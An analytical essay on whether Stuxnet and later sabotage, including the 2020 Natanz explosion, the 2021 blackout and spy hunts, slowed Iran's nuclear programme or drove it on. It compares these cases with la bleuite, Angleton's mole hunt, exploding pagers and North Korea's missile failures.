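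Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Sceptics often point to such growth, but it shows only that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, because a stock grows as long as the plant produces anything.

Barzashka's argument has the same problem where it relies on rising production. Her paper, as quoted by Datamation, says that Stuxnet "was of net benefit to Iran" and that Iran increased its nuclear potential while the world thought the programme had suffered a setback. The worm also exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed, and production rose the following year. But nobody has shown how much time Iran saved by fixing those weaknesses, and production might have risen faster without the attack. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports that intelligence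 agencies insisted the worm had undoubtedly slowed production, though they also had an interest in saying so.

Two of her other points are stronger. She calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, which is fair, since nobody knows how many controllers it infected. (The journal's own summary of *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* goes too far in calling the claim that Stuxnet stalled Iran "easily refuted", because inconclusive evidence can't refute it.) She also argues that the attack came at a bad time. Firstpost quotes her as saying that a cyber-attack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun to make weapons-grade material, which it had not. On this view, a delay of several months could be real but of little use to the attacker.

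Some of the disagreement may also come from confusing the length of a disruption with the delay it causes. A plant that runs at two-thirds capacity for 18 months, for example, loses six months of output. Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had by then largely recovered from the attack. Stuxnet could therefore have disrupted the plant for a year or two without delaying it by nearly as long.

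### Repair or reaction?

The inspectors' counts allow a rough estimate of the time lost at the plant. Iran was running only six of A26's 18 cascades at each count from November 2009 to August 2010, almost ten months. If it would otherwise have run 12, as it did in June 2009, it lost about two months' output from the two working modules. If it would have run all 18, it lost a little over three months' output. The third module, A28, was nearly complete in November but enriched no uranium. If Iran would have run that as well, the total loss was about five and a half months. These estimates assume that every cascade was equally productive and that nothing changed between the counts.

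None of these figures comes near 18 months. Subtracting repair time from the official estimate would not give the indirect delay, because the estimate covers a different quantity and a longer period, and it may be too high.

The shortfall at the plant also can't be divided neatly between repair and Iran's reaction. If Iran would otherwise have run all 18 cascades, A26 lost about 118 cascade-months (a cascade-month is one cascade standing unused for one month). Repair's share depends on where the broken centrifuges were, which the IAEA did not report. If they were concentrated in six cascades, and Iran took until late May to restore them, repair accounts for at most 40 cascade-months, or a third. If they were spread over all 11 cascades that Iran switched off, the entire shutdown might count as repair, which makes about 80 cascade-months, or two-thirds.

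The remaining third comes from cascades that were under vacuum but received no uranium. Broken centrifuges don't explain those. Perhaps the engineers were watching for hidden damage, but 12 cascades were already in this state in November 2009, before the large loss, and six had been in June. Iran may just have had ordinary trouble starting up a new module, or an earlier attack may have frightened it.

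A shortage of centrifuges probably did not hold A26 back. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of new machines arriving to replace those Iran had lost. By late May 2010 Iran had brought six of A26's cascades back under vacuum, roughly the equivalent of the 1,000 centrifuges it had replaced, and A28 next door held thousands more unused centrifuges. This suggests that something other than repair kept the plant below capacity. Caution could explain it, but so could a shortage of controllers, which the German manufacturer Siemens had stopped selling to Iran.

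Centrifuges might have become scarce later. The Institute estimated in 2011 that Iran had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s and had already used up about 11,000, including the 1,000 it attributed to Stuxnet. Such a limit would make the direct damage more serious only once Iran reached it, so it can't explain a delay in 2010.

Diagnosing the failures must have taken time, but a cascade can be under repair and under investigation at once, so the centrifuge counts can't separate the two. In November 2010 Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have been dealing with damage, or it may have been removing the worm from its computers, and the removal would count as reaction. The worm was public knowledge by then, so even a search for it would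 have been a response to its exposure rather than to unexplained failures.

There is hardly anything to measure for the other entries. The loss of staff might have delayed Iran a great deal if the dismissed people understood the control system, and hardly at all if they were easy to replace. The men with radios were a minor form of security drag, and most of the arrests and new security rules came after the worm was exposed. The Institute thought that Iran must have become less sure of the goods it smuggled in. It expected Iran to make more of its own parts, which would be of lower quality and cause further delay, but it did not estimate how many months this would add.

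The plant's maintenance records might settle the question if they show when operators shut down each cascade, how many of its centrifuges had failed, and how long the cascade stood ready before they fed uranium into it again.

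## How did Iran behave once it expected sabotage?

Iran had reason to expect sabotage well before researchers exposed Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. *Operation Sabotage*, Lake's article from that July, reports that Iran hanged an electronics dealer, Ali Ashtari, in 2008. He had confessed to bugging the equipment of senior Revolutionary Guards with viruses and tracking devices that Israel gave him. A year earlier, Iran had announced that it had broken up a ring that passed nuclear intelligence to Britain. Stuxnet therefore strengthened an existing suspicion, and some of the arrests and checks that followed would probably have happened without it.

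Much of what outsiders know about these measures comes from Iranian officials. They had reason to reassure the public and frighten would-be spies, so an announcement that they had caught saboteurs is weak evidence that there were any.

### Arrests and restricted access

In early October 2010 the intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said Iran had detained several spies behind the cyber-attacks on its nuclear programme. Common Dreams (2010) reported that he did not say when they were arrested or whether they were Iranian. The Independent's *Iran acknowledges espionage at nuclear facilities* reported two detainees and noted that Moslehi had not clearly linked them to Stuxnet. The possibility raised in The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran may have executed nuclear staffers over Stuxnet* remains unverified.

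A few days later Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organisation, admitted that some of his staff had passed secrets to the West, and described his response. *Iran acknowledges Western spies got inside its nuclear program* (Daragahi, 2010) reports that staff no longer had easy access to information, and that the security department regularly interviewed them and handed out pamphlets on how spies recruit. Salehi told reporters that not everyone needed to see all the organisation's data (also reported in the Iran Times). He had also improved pay and conditions to make engineers less tempted by offers from abroad.

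This describes compartmentalisation, and it is the best account of a change inside the programme because it comes from the man who ordered the change. But he also claimed that leaks had become "almost impossible", so he may have exaggerated how strict the new rules were. How much the rules slowed the work depends on what they covered. The leaked information concerned foreign purchases, which an attacker needs to know about to tamper with a delivery. Centrifuge engineers could work almost as fast without purchasing records, but losing access to test results could slow them a great deal. Better pay would have saved time if it persuaded good engineers to stay.

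Fear of Stuxnet also stopped work at a plant the worm had apparently not damaged. KUNC's *Inside The United States' Secret Sabotage Of Iran* reports that the Russians finishing the Bushehr power reactor halted work to find out whether the worm had infected it. Iran said the worm had reached only some employees' laptops. If so, all the lost time was indirect delay. But the stoppage may have been short, and the reactor was already late. Salehi did not blame the worm for any of the lateness.

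### Parts that might be traps

Iran had good grounds to distrust its suppliers. Centrifuges spin in a vacuum, and losing it in a cascade could destroy hundreds of them. Albright told Lake that two American government laboratories, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, had modified German vacuum pumps to either carry bugs or break down in use, and that the pumps ended up in Iran and Libya. A senior intelligence official confirmed the account to Lake. Albright told KUNC that saboteurs had also tampered with motors, and that international inspectors had found equipment in Iran that had passed through an American laboratory. Iran blamed the loss of about 50 centrifuges in 2006 on tampered power supplies imported through Turkey.

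Sabotaged goods can cause delay even after the buyer discovers the sabotage. Gus Weiss, an official on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, helped plan a CIA operation in the early 1980s that fed faulty technology to Soviet purchasing agents. He believed that the United States "still could not lose" if the KGB discovered the scheme, because the Soviets would then reject good equipment along with the bad. A target that expects sabotage has less reason to doubt its own competence when equipment fails, but by Weiss's argument it has more reason to suspect the goods it buys.

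American officials hoped for the same effect in Iran. One told Lake that sabotage "forces the Iranians to make machine parts themselves", which can slow the work. Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, told KUNC that such programmes build paranoia over time, because Iran has to be extremely careful about anything it buys. Neither gave an example of a part that arrived late.

Slow purchasing may also not have held Iran back at the time. In mid-2010 over half of its installed centrifuges had been idle for months, a RAND analyst told Lake, so a delay in getting parts for additional centrifuges would not have slowed the program unless the idle ones needed the same parts.

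Iran made several public accusations over the next few years:

| Date | Accusation | What Iran said it had found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Siemens hid small explosives in equipment for the nuclear programme | Experts removed them before they went off |
| March 2014 | Foreign agents tampered with pumps for the unfinished Arak reactor | Scientists noticed the fault before using the pumps |
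| August–September 2014 | Suppliers sold Iran valves, pumps, motors and modems meant for sabotage or spying | Officials put the equipment on show in Tehran |
| January 2015 | A foreign country sabotaged tanks for carrying heavy water | Experts foiled the attempt "in recent weeks" |

Siemens denied the charge and said its nuclear division had done no business with Iran since 1979, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran accuses Siemens of nuclear sabotage*. Fox News' *Iran accuses Siemens of nuclear sabotage* points out that the parts might have reached Iran through third parties without the company's knowledge. Three of the four accusations came from the Atomic Energy Organisation, mainly from Asghar Zarean, its deputy head for security, whose job was to foil such plots. In Gulf News' *Iran claims sabotage attempt at nuke plant*, he says that the contractor who sold the Arak pumps did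 not know they were faulty. That is plausible if someone had tampered with them earlier in the supply chain, but also if the pumps were simply bad. The organisation had once blamed itself for damage caused by sabotage, and it could later have blamed saboteurs for its own poor purchases.

The exhibition is better evidence, because outsiders could look at the equipment. King's College London's *Sabotage?* (2014) calls the equipment "allegedly sabotaged", but found it useful for showing what Iran bought abroad and how. The display does not date each purchase, but together with the Arak pumps it suggests that suspicion had led Iran to inspect foreign goods rather than stop buying them. If an inspection finds a fault before the part is installed, Iran loses the time it takes to test and replace the part, but may save the months it would have taken to rebuild a wrecked cascade.

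### Scientists and inspectors

Between January 2010 and January 2012 attackers killed at least four scientists linked to the programme, two of them with bombs attached to their cars. A fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived an attack and became head of the Atomic Energy Organisation. Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks* says that the killings, widely attributed to Israel, stopped after the United States publicly denounced them. They resumed in November 2020, when attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western officials regarded as the founder of Iran's weapons research, while he was travelling with bodyguards.

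A scientist's death delays a project directly, by the time it takes to find a replacement, and indirectly, through the guards, the changed routes and the colleagues who leave or never apply. Salehi's pamphlets already included advice on protecting scientists' lives, and in 2014 Zarean said that Iran had disrupted foreign attempts to recruit its experts, according to a caption in the Las Vegas Sun (2014). Neither shows how many people stayed away from nuclear work. Chatham House's *Iran* (2023) notes that enrichment kept increasing despite the covert campaign, but the growth of a plant that makes low-enriched uranium is weak evidence about a weapons expert's unfinished research.

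Within days of Fakhrizadeh's killing, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to restrict inspections. Members had already drafted the bill, so the killing probably only sped up its passage.

Abbasi had meanwhile begun to suspect the IAEA. In September 2012 he told its member states that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant near Qom, on 17 August. Early the next morning, he said, an inspector had asked to make an unannounced visit. DW's *Iran suggests sabotage at IAEA* (2012) quotes him asking whether the two events were connected. He offered no evidence of a connection beyond the timing. But this form of suspicion does little to delay the programme, because engineers don't need inspectors to enrich uranium. Keeping inspectors out may even save the engineers some work, while foreign governments lose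 information about what the plant is doing.

### The explosion of July 2020

On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed most of a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium faster than the old IR-1. Iranian officials estimated the delay at several months, and outside experts at one or two years, according to *Explosion at Natanz* (Rouhi, 2020, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The Institute for Science and International Security thought the workshop was Iran's only building suitable for mass assembly, could produce several thousand centrifuges a year, and would take at least a year to replace.

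These are mainly estimates of direct delay. The search for a cause seems to have been quick, since Iran announced on 5 July that it knew the cause but would keep it secret for security reasons. Even if that was partly bluster, people suspect an attack more readily when a building is ruined than when a few extra rotors break, and Iran had by then suspected sabotage for a decade. A member of parliament accused IAEA inspectors of "infiltration" and "espionage".

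Iran's spokesman promised a larger workshop with more modern equipment, and "round-the-clock work" to make up the lost time. Rouhi argued that the sabotage would backfire because Iran would rebuild on a bigger scale and put its most sensitive work underground, and because the attack would help hardliners who wanted to enrich faster and expel inspectors. She thought sabotage could at best delay the programme, and might persuade Iran's leaders to pursue a weapon.

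Her forecast about tunnels was right. According to BenLurkin's repost *IAEA says nuclear watchdog has observed construction at Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* (2026), Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, recalled that the Iranians had said they would put everything "inside a mountain", where it would be safe from attack. Pickaxe Mountain is about two kilometres from the Natanz plant. A satellite study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarised in OKDiario's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (2026), dates the start of work there to 2020. Digging and early construction continued until April 2024, followed by a quieter period until January 2026.

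Moving underground is a source of indirect delay. Iran installed thousands of advanced centrifuges in the years after the explosion, so it must have assembled them somewhere without waiting for the tunnels. The tunnels probably added to its capacity, and building them delayed the programme only as far as it drew engineers and money away from other work. If Iran could have replaced the surface workshop in a year but had waited for the tunnels instead, moving underground would have delayed it by several more years.

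The 2015 nuclear agreement had kept the same workshop closed for roughly three years without breaking anything, which is longer than most estimates of the delay caused by the damage. Iran began building the workshop in 2012, left it shut after signing the agreement, and opened it in 2018, soon after the United States withdrew.

### The blackout of April 2021

On 11 April 2021 a power failure suddenly stopped the centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz, which can wreck them. Iran called it sabotage and blamed Israel. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that an explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power system and that restoring production could take at least nine months. Like the estimates for Stuxnet, this estimate came from anonymous officials who gave no calculation.

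The IAEA's figures suggest a real but shorter interruption, at least at first. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by about 525 kilograms in the quarter to February 2021, but by only about 273 in the quarter to May. If growth would otherwise have continued at the earlier pace, Iran lost about six weeks' output. The agency took its May figure about six weeks after the blackout, so the plant may have produced very little in that time. Some of the shortfall arose because Iran enriched part of the stock further, which reduces its weight. The figures also don't separate time spent on repairs from time spent looking for other traps.

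Within a week of the blackout, Iranian state television named Reza Karimi as the suspected insider and said he had left the country before it happened. Whether or not he was guilty, the announcement let managers tell everyone else that the culprit was gone, but it left open whether he had helpers and what else he might have tampered with.

Iran's reaction to the blackout is the best evidence that sabotage can speed up a programme. Within days it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, up from a previous maximum of 20, using centrifuges in an above-ground pilot plant. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, so reaching 60 per cent takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material. The IAEA estimated that Iran had over 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium by June 2025, according to Vered Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile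 after losing access*.

The timing strongly suggests that the blackout influenced the decision. But Iran had also just begun talks in Vienna on reviving the 2015 agreement, and highly enriched uranium gave it something to bargain with. Iran could raise the level of enrichment using the centrifuges that still worked, even on the day it lost most of its output, so the rise to 60 per cent does not show that the plant recovered quickly. Sabotage may have deprived Iran of weeks or months of production but also brought it closer to a weapon by changing what its leaders were willing to do.

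### Spy hunts after the war of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known working enrichment plants. i24NEWS's *Iran executes a man after being accused by the Supreme Court* reports that Iranian authorities said afterwards they had detained over 700 people suspected of spying or collaborating with Israel. A law that took effect that October widened the use of the death penalty for people who spy for or otherwise help Israel, the United States or other states Iran considers hostile.

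Iran stepped up its search for spies and saboteurs after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Its intelligence ministry claimed to have arrested 131 terrorists, spies and saboteurs during 39 days of fighting, according to *Iran Arrests 131 Terrorists, Spies And Saboteurs During 39-Day US-Israeli Conflict* (Gothi, 2026). In June, *В Иране арестованы 480 человек по обвинению в связях с Израилем* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported 480 arrests over alleged links to the two countries and noted that the authorities had disclosed no names or evidence. These totals may overlap. Executions continued through the summer. Two men were hanged on 3 August, according to *Iran Executes Two Men Convicted of Spying for Israel* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), and another on 19 September.

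Few of the known cases involve the nuclear programme. Hossein Pedaran, the man hanged in September, had allegedly told Israel about missile sites near Isfahan that it later struck, according to Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026). Infostart's *Kémkedés miatt halálra ítéltek egy férfit Iránban* (2026) reports that a man executed in May had worked for a space-research body. The clearest nuclear case is Mehdi Farid, who was hanged on 22 April. Two human rights groups told AFP that he had worked for the Atomic Energy Organisation. The judiciary described him as a manager in a civil defence body, but that body denied it.

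Farid's case shows how the war led Iran to punish suspects more severely. According to Khaleej Times' *Iran executes former nuclear employee on spying charges* (2026), the authorities arrested him in May 2023 and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The prosecutor appealed, and a new trial in July 2025, the month after the bombing, ended in a death sentence. His colleagues may have become more afraid of being accused, and slower to report a mistake or speak to a foreign supplier, but no outsider has shown this so far.

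There was much less work left to delay. In July 2026 satellite images showed little movement at the bombed sites of Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026). But Pickaxe Mountain was busier than at any time since digging began. A satellite study concluded in September that Iran had probably moved from excavation to building inside, but the images can't confirm that the mountain holds centrifuges. Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved some centrifuges there the previous autumn. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the agency had no concrete information about activity at the site.

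Iran has also kept inspectors out of the bombed plants since the war. It has never let them into another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which it declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know exactly where that plant was or what was in it. Enikos' *Ιράν* reports that Iran had told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed under the threat of attack. Rouhi's warning about inspections has come true, though after open war rather than sabotage alone.

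### Did suspicion slow Iran or drive it on?

Those who think the campaign slowed Iran year after year can cite the combined burden of the country's precautions. Iran restricted staff access to information, had experts take foreign parts apart, and put a new building project inside a mountain. David Kay, who once led weapons inspections in Iraq, told Lake that such operations had done more to slow weapons programmes than any sanctions. Sanger made a more modest claim in a 2016 article that the Belfer Center reproduces. He wrote that covert action had set Iran back repeatedly, "if briefly", and had convinced Iran's elite that their secrets were out.

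The opposite reading is that exposure helped Iran, because engineers who knew about Stuxnet could stop blaming themselves and each attack taught them what to protect. In *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program* (2012), the political scientist Richard Maher calls the campaign "increasingly ineffective, self-defeating, and counterproductive". He accepts that covert action was meant to buy time for diplomacy and sanctions rather than to cripple the programme, but argues that it deepened hostility between Washington and Tehran and so made a compromise harder. Iran signed an agreement three years later. It might have signed sooner without the sabotage, but the hostility did not prevent a deal, and Sanger counts covert pressure among the reasons for it.

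Maher and Rouhi are concerned less with the speed of the work than with what Iran's leaders wanted. Their argument can be right even if every spy hunt cost the engineers time, because a government can lose months to suspicion and respond by choosing a more dangerous goal. The output figures mostly measure speed, and they fit the two readings unevenly:

| Evidence | Which reading it favours | What else could explain it |
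|---|---|---|
| Output rose from about 85 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month in late 2009 to about 120 in mid-2010, with over half the centrifuges idle | Idle machines suggest delay; rising output suggests recovery | More machines in use; poor design |
| Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2015, against about 8,500 in 2010, but ran only about half | Against a large, lasting slowdown | Building up capacity to trade away in talks; sanctions on parts |
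| Centrifuges and stock fell sharply after 2015 | Neither | The nuclear agreement |
| Growth of the stock roughly halved in early 2021 | Delay, though mostly direct | Further enrichment of existing stock |
| Enrichment rose to 60 per cent in 2021 | Sabotage drove Iran on | The collapse of the agreement; bargaining |
| Enrichment largely stopped after June 2025 | Neither | Bombing |

Iran doubled its installed centrifuges between 2010 and 2015, even though it had good reason to distrust the parts. This is the most useful figure for testing whether suspicion slowed the program, since most of the spy hunts, tighter access rules and accusations against suppliers came in those years. Those who believe in a lasting slowdown would say that Iran might have added more machines if it had trusted the parts. But they need evidence of this, such as deliveries held up for tests or halls waiting for security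 clearance, and the idle centrifuges suggest that Iran was short of something other than machines.

It is hard to tell how much the fear of sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear programme, because sanctions also restricted its purchases and pushed it to make its own parts. Some of the delay may also have been ordinary failure. Hymans points out in *Botching the Bomb*, an essay adapted from his 2012 book, that nuclear weapons programmes often fail on their own, and Michael Adler of the Wilson Center told Lake that inexperience or poor design could explain the trouble at Natanz.

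The years after 2018 are also hard to interpret. Iran's supreme leader ordered a large increase in enrichment capacity when the United States left the agreement. That was two years before the explosion at the workshop, so much of the later growth was already planned, and only growth beyond that plan could be a reaction to sabotage. The rise to 60 per cent enrichment is the most likely such reaction, and Iran began it within days of an attack that had visibly damaged its plant.

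## Why do some targets turn on themselves and others do not?

Few of the known victims of Iran's spy hunts worked on its nuclear programme, and the engineers kept installing centrifuges. In Algeria, a French deception that caused no physical damage itself led a rebel army to torture and kill hundreds of its own members, perhaps thousands. Suspicion evidently harms some organisations far more than others, so an attacker or a defender would learn very little from an average.

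### La bleuite

The National Liberation Front (FLN) fought France for Algerian independence from 1954 to 1962. It divided the country into military regions called wilayas, and Colonel Amirouche commanded Wilaya III, in the mountains of Kabylia. In Algiers, Captain Paul-Alain Léger of French intelligence had persuaded some captured FLN members to work for him. Their blue workmen's overalls gave the affair its name, la bleuite, roughly "the blue sickness".

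Accounts differ in detail, but most begin with a young woman called Rosa, whom Léger arrested around the start of 1958. He told her there were traitors in the FLN and let her see a letter with the rebel army's stamp, which suggested that one of its officers had been writing to him. Then he let her go. When she reached the mountains, Captain Ahcène Mahiouz, who already distrusted recruits from Algiers, interrogated her, and she named an officer as a French agent. Mahiouz tortured suspects until they confessed and named others, whom he then arrested.

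Krause (2019), in *'A War to the Death'*, reviews the memoir of Remy Mauduit, an FLN intelligence officer who survived the purge. Many of Mauduit's comrades made false confessions under torture. False confessions mislead investigators because they look like proof and supply new suspects, so the purge could continue with little further help from Léger. In August 1958 Amirouche warned the other commanders of a vast plot, and the purge spread to neighbouring Wilaya IV, where about 500 people died.

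The FLN was ready to believe in such a plot. According to Krause, French intelligence exploited some leaders' existing paranoia, and thousands of members came under suspicion because they had a French education. Ageron (1998), in *Complots et purges dans l'armée de libération algérienne (1958-1961)*, blames spy mania, fear of betrayal and sectarianism. But the fear had some basis, because Léger did have agents inside the movement. FLN officers also knew how such a deception worked because they had carried one out themselves. In 1956 the French had secretly armed a force of Kabyles to fight the rebels, but the FLN had chosen many of the men, and they eventually joined its army with their French weapons.

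Nobody knows how many people the purge killed. French officers estimated 3,000 to 4,000, though they had reason to boast, and another estimate is about 1,800. Papers found on Amirouche's body after his death in March 1959 recorded 542 trials. They listed 54 people as released and 152 as condemned to death, and most of the other 336 died under torture. That would mean fewer than 500 deaths, but the papers may leave out people who never had a trial. The figure of 12,000 that some histories give covers the FLN's internal purges throughout the war.

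Léger's deception did no physical damage, so the FLN's reaction caused all the losses. Besides killing its own members, Wilaya III stopped recruiting, arrested young people who arrived from Algiers, cancelled private mail and banned travel without a permit. These rules must have badly hampered a guerrilla force that depended on volunteers and had to keep moving. Ageron concludes that the purges often decimated the officers and demoralised the men.

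It is impossible to measure the purge's effect in months of delay, because the French army began a huge offensive in Kabylia in July 1959 and the region's later weakness therefore has at least two causes. Algeria became independent three years later, so the purge did not decide the war, but it is unclear how much the purge prolonged it.

The purge also turned a falsely suspected member against the FLN. Mauduit's comrades detained and tortured him in 1960 because French intelligence had made him look like an agent. He escaped, surrendered to a French unit and helped it hunt the men who had tortured him. Krause warns, however, that the memoir does not explain how Mauduit knows about events he did not see.

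### Angleton's mole hunt

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, spent much of the 1960s looking for a Soviet agent inside the agency. He had a personal reason to fear betrayal, because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be working for Moscow. In December 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected to the Americans. He said that the KGB had an agent in the CIA, codenamed Sasha, whose real name probably began with K, and that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit Golitsyn.

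Angleton believed Golitsyn's warning that the KGB would send false defectors. The theory was almost impossible to disprove, since any defector who contradicted Golitsyn could be one of them. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964, the CIA imprisoned him for over three years, mostly in solitary confinement, before it accepted him as genuine. Investigators meanwhile examined dozens of the agency's own staff. They focused on officers who spoke Russian or came from Slavic families, the people best able to recruit Soviet officials. Several careers stalled, and the agency forced out Peter Karlow, who came under suspicion partly because Golitsyn had said the mole's name began with K. In 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the CIA to compensate officers it had wrongly suspected.

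The hunt never identified a Soviet agent among the CIA's career staff. Most historians think Golitsyn was a real defector who exaggerated what he knew. If so, suspicion alone disrupted the CIA, without a KGB plan to sabotage it.

William Colby, the director who forced Angleton out, thought this suspicion had badly hampered the recruitment of Soviet agents because officers treated promising volunteers as plants. Other former officers said recruitment had almost stopped. Tennent Bagley, a former deputy head of the division responsible for the Soviet Union, denied any such paralysis. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can count the good sources who would otherwise have come forward or been believed.

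Much later, the mole hunt may have had the opposite effect, making CIA officers too reluctant to suspect one another. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, and the agency took almost nine years to catch him. Many former officers blame the delay partly on this reluctance, which they trace to the memory of Angleton.

### Bad cartridges and exploding pagers

Léger's deception and Golitsyn's warning left no broken equipment for technicians to examine. During the Vietnam War, by contrast, a secret American unit called the Studies and Observations Group tried to create distrust by planting sabotaged ammunition. In a programme called Eldest Son (about 1967 to 1969), it replaced the propellant in rifle cartridges with high explosive, so that the rifle would blow up when a soldier fired it. It also doctored machine-gun rounds and mortar shells. Patrols left the bad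 ammunition, mixed with good, where North Vietnamese or Viet Cong soldiers would find it.

The Americans hoped the soldiers would lose faith in their weapons and in China, which supplied them. They forged documents that blamed poor Chinese manufacturing, and publicly warned their own troops not to fire captured rifles. They planted a tiny number of rifle cartridges compared with the ammunition an army uses. Published counts range from under 4,000 to over 11,000, partly because they stop at different dates.

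American veterans say intercepted messages showed real concern about exploding weapons. But there is no good evidence that Vietnamese forces purged anyone, rejected Chinese ammunition or fought less as a result. They had no other source of rifles on that scale, so even a frightened soldier had to keep using the one he had. The forged documents also let them blame someone outside their own ranks.

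The militant group Hezbollah did have another device to use when its pagers exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024. Rovner and colleagues report that the explosions, almost certainly Israel's work, killed at least 12 people and injured thousands. Hezbollah members switched to walkie-talkies, which exploded the next day. Rovner and colleagues put the second day's deaths at 39, but Lebanese officials gave totals of about that for both days together, so 39 is probably the combined figure.

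Hezbollah had chosen pagers because it feared that Israel was spying on more modern equipment. But few companies still made pagers, so this precaution made it easier for Israel to get its own devices into the supply chain.

According to Rovner and colleagues, the explosions "devastated Hezbollah communications", and members stopped trusting their equipment. When Israel invaded soon afterwards, wounded and isolated members struggled to organise a defence of southern Lebanon. This is good evidence that the explosions had a large effect, but not that Hezbollah greatly overreacted. Some of the effect was direct damage, since thousands of people were hurt, and throwing away a walkie-talkie after the first day was sensible. Israel also killed many of Hezbollah's commanders in air strikes during the same fortnight, so it is hard to tell how much of the disorder came from distrust.

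Rovner and colleagues point out that giving up radios also limits what an armed group can plan, because its members have to meet or send messengers. Hezbollah must also have looked for culprits in its own ranks, but no purge like the Algerian one has come to light. It knew within two days which devices Israel had tampered with, and it was soon fighting a war.

### North Korea's missile failures

Seven of North Korea's eight Musudan missile tests in 2016 failed. The country's leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging the launches. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been trying to sabotage them for several years, using cyber and electronic methods. The Diplomat's *‘Left-of-Launch’ Cyber Efforts Against North Korea* notes that the newspaper could not confirm that these efforts had any effect.

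Nobody has confirmed it since, and the failures can be explained without sabotage, because new missiles often fail. The Diplomat compares them with the failed tests of Russia's Bulava, a submarine-launched missile, which apparently happened because the Russian aerospace industry was still recovering from the end of the Cold War. It adds that, after the report, Russian engineers might wonder whether someone had interfered with the Bulava too, although there was no evidence that anyone had. A leak about sabotage in one country can therefore create suspicion in another, even if nobody has attacked it.

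Kim could carry out purges and had done so elsewhere. South Korea's intelligence service said in February 2017 that he had executed five senior security officials for making false reports. But he treated his missile engineers as heroes. State media showed him embracing them after the Musudan's one success, and carrying one on his back after an engine test the following March. He also gave scientists new flats in Pyongyang.

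North Korea then stopped testing the Musudan and turned to missiles with a different engine. It tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017 and a larger one in November. If American sabotage caused some of the 2016 failures, it may have delayed the Musudan or led the engineers to drop a poor design sooner. But the search for saboteurs did not prevent rapid progress within a year. Outsiders know almost nothing about how the search was conducted or whether it led to dismissals, so it may still have ruined people whom state media never mentioned.

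### Hymans on scientists and politicians

The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers a reason why some leaders harm their own technical projects. He counts seven countries that began dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, three had succeeded by 2012, six had failed and Iran's result was still open. The three successes took about 17 years on average, even though nuclear knowledge had become easier to get.

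He blames this slowdown on management. Nuclear research needs large numbers of skilled people who are committed, creative and willing to cooperate, and they work best when managers respect their professional judgement. When politicians rely on fear and greed instead, staff avoid decisions and blame each other. He rejects the most common explanations for the slowdown. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began. Leaders did lose interest in some projects, but he thinks this was usually because the projects were already going badly.

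Iraq is his main example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of the nuclear programme. He made scientists compete by repeating one another's work, and when progress stalled he demanded new methods that made the earlier work useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

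Obeidi's answer helps explain why a purge can harm a project beyond the loss of the work of the people it removes. Those who remain learn to hide bad news. Engineers who fear punishment for a fault have good reason to conceal it, and a concealed fault takes longer to diagnose. Managers also plan around estimates that nobody believes. These effects do not depend on whether the people punished had done anything wrong.

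But fear alone does not seem to be enough to slow a project. Stalin's government ruled by terror, yet it built an atomic bomb by 1949. Hymans quotes the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists kept their autonomy within the system the police state set up to manage them. China's project went badly when Mao interfered with the Communist Party, and well while the party could keep him away. On this account, arresting guards and purchasing officials might do a laboratory little harm. Its work would be seriously delayed if politicians removed the leading scientists or began to overrule their technical decisions.

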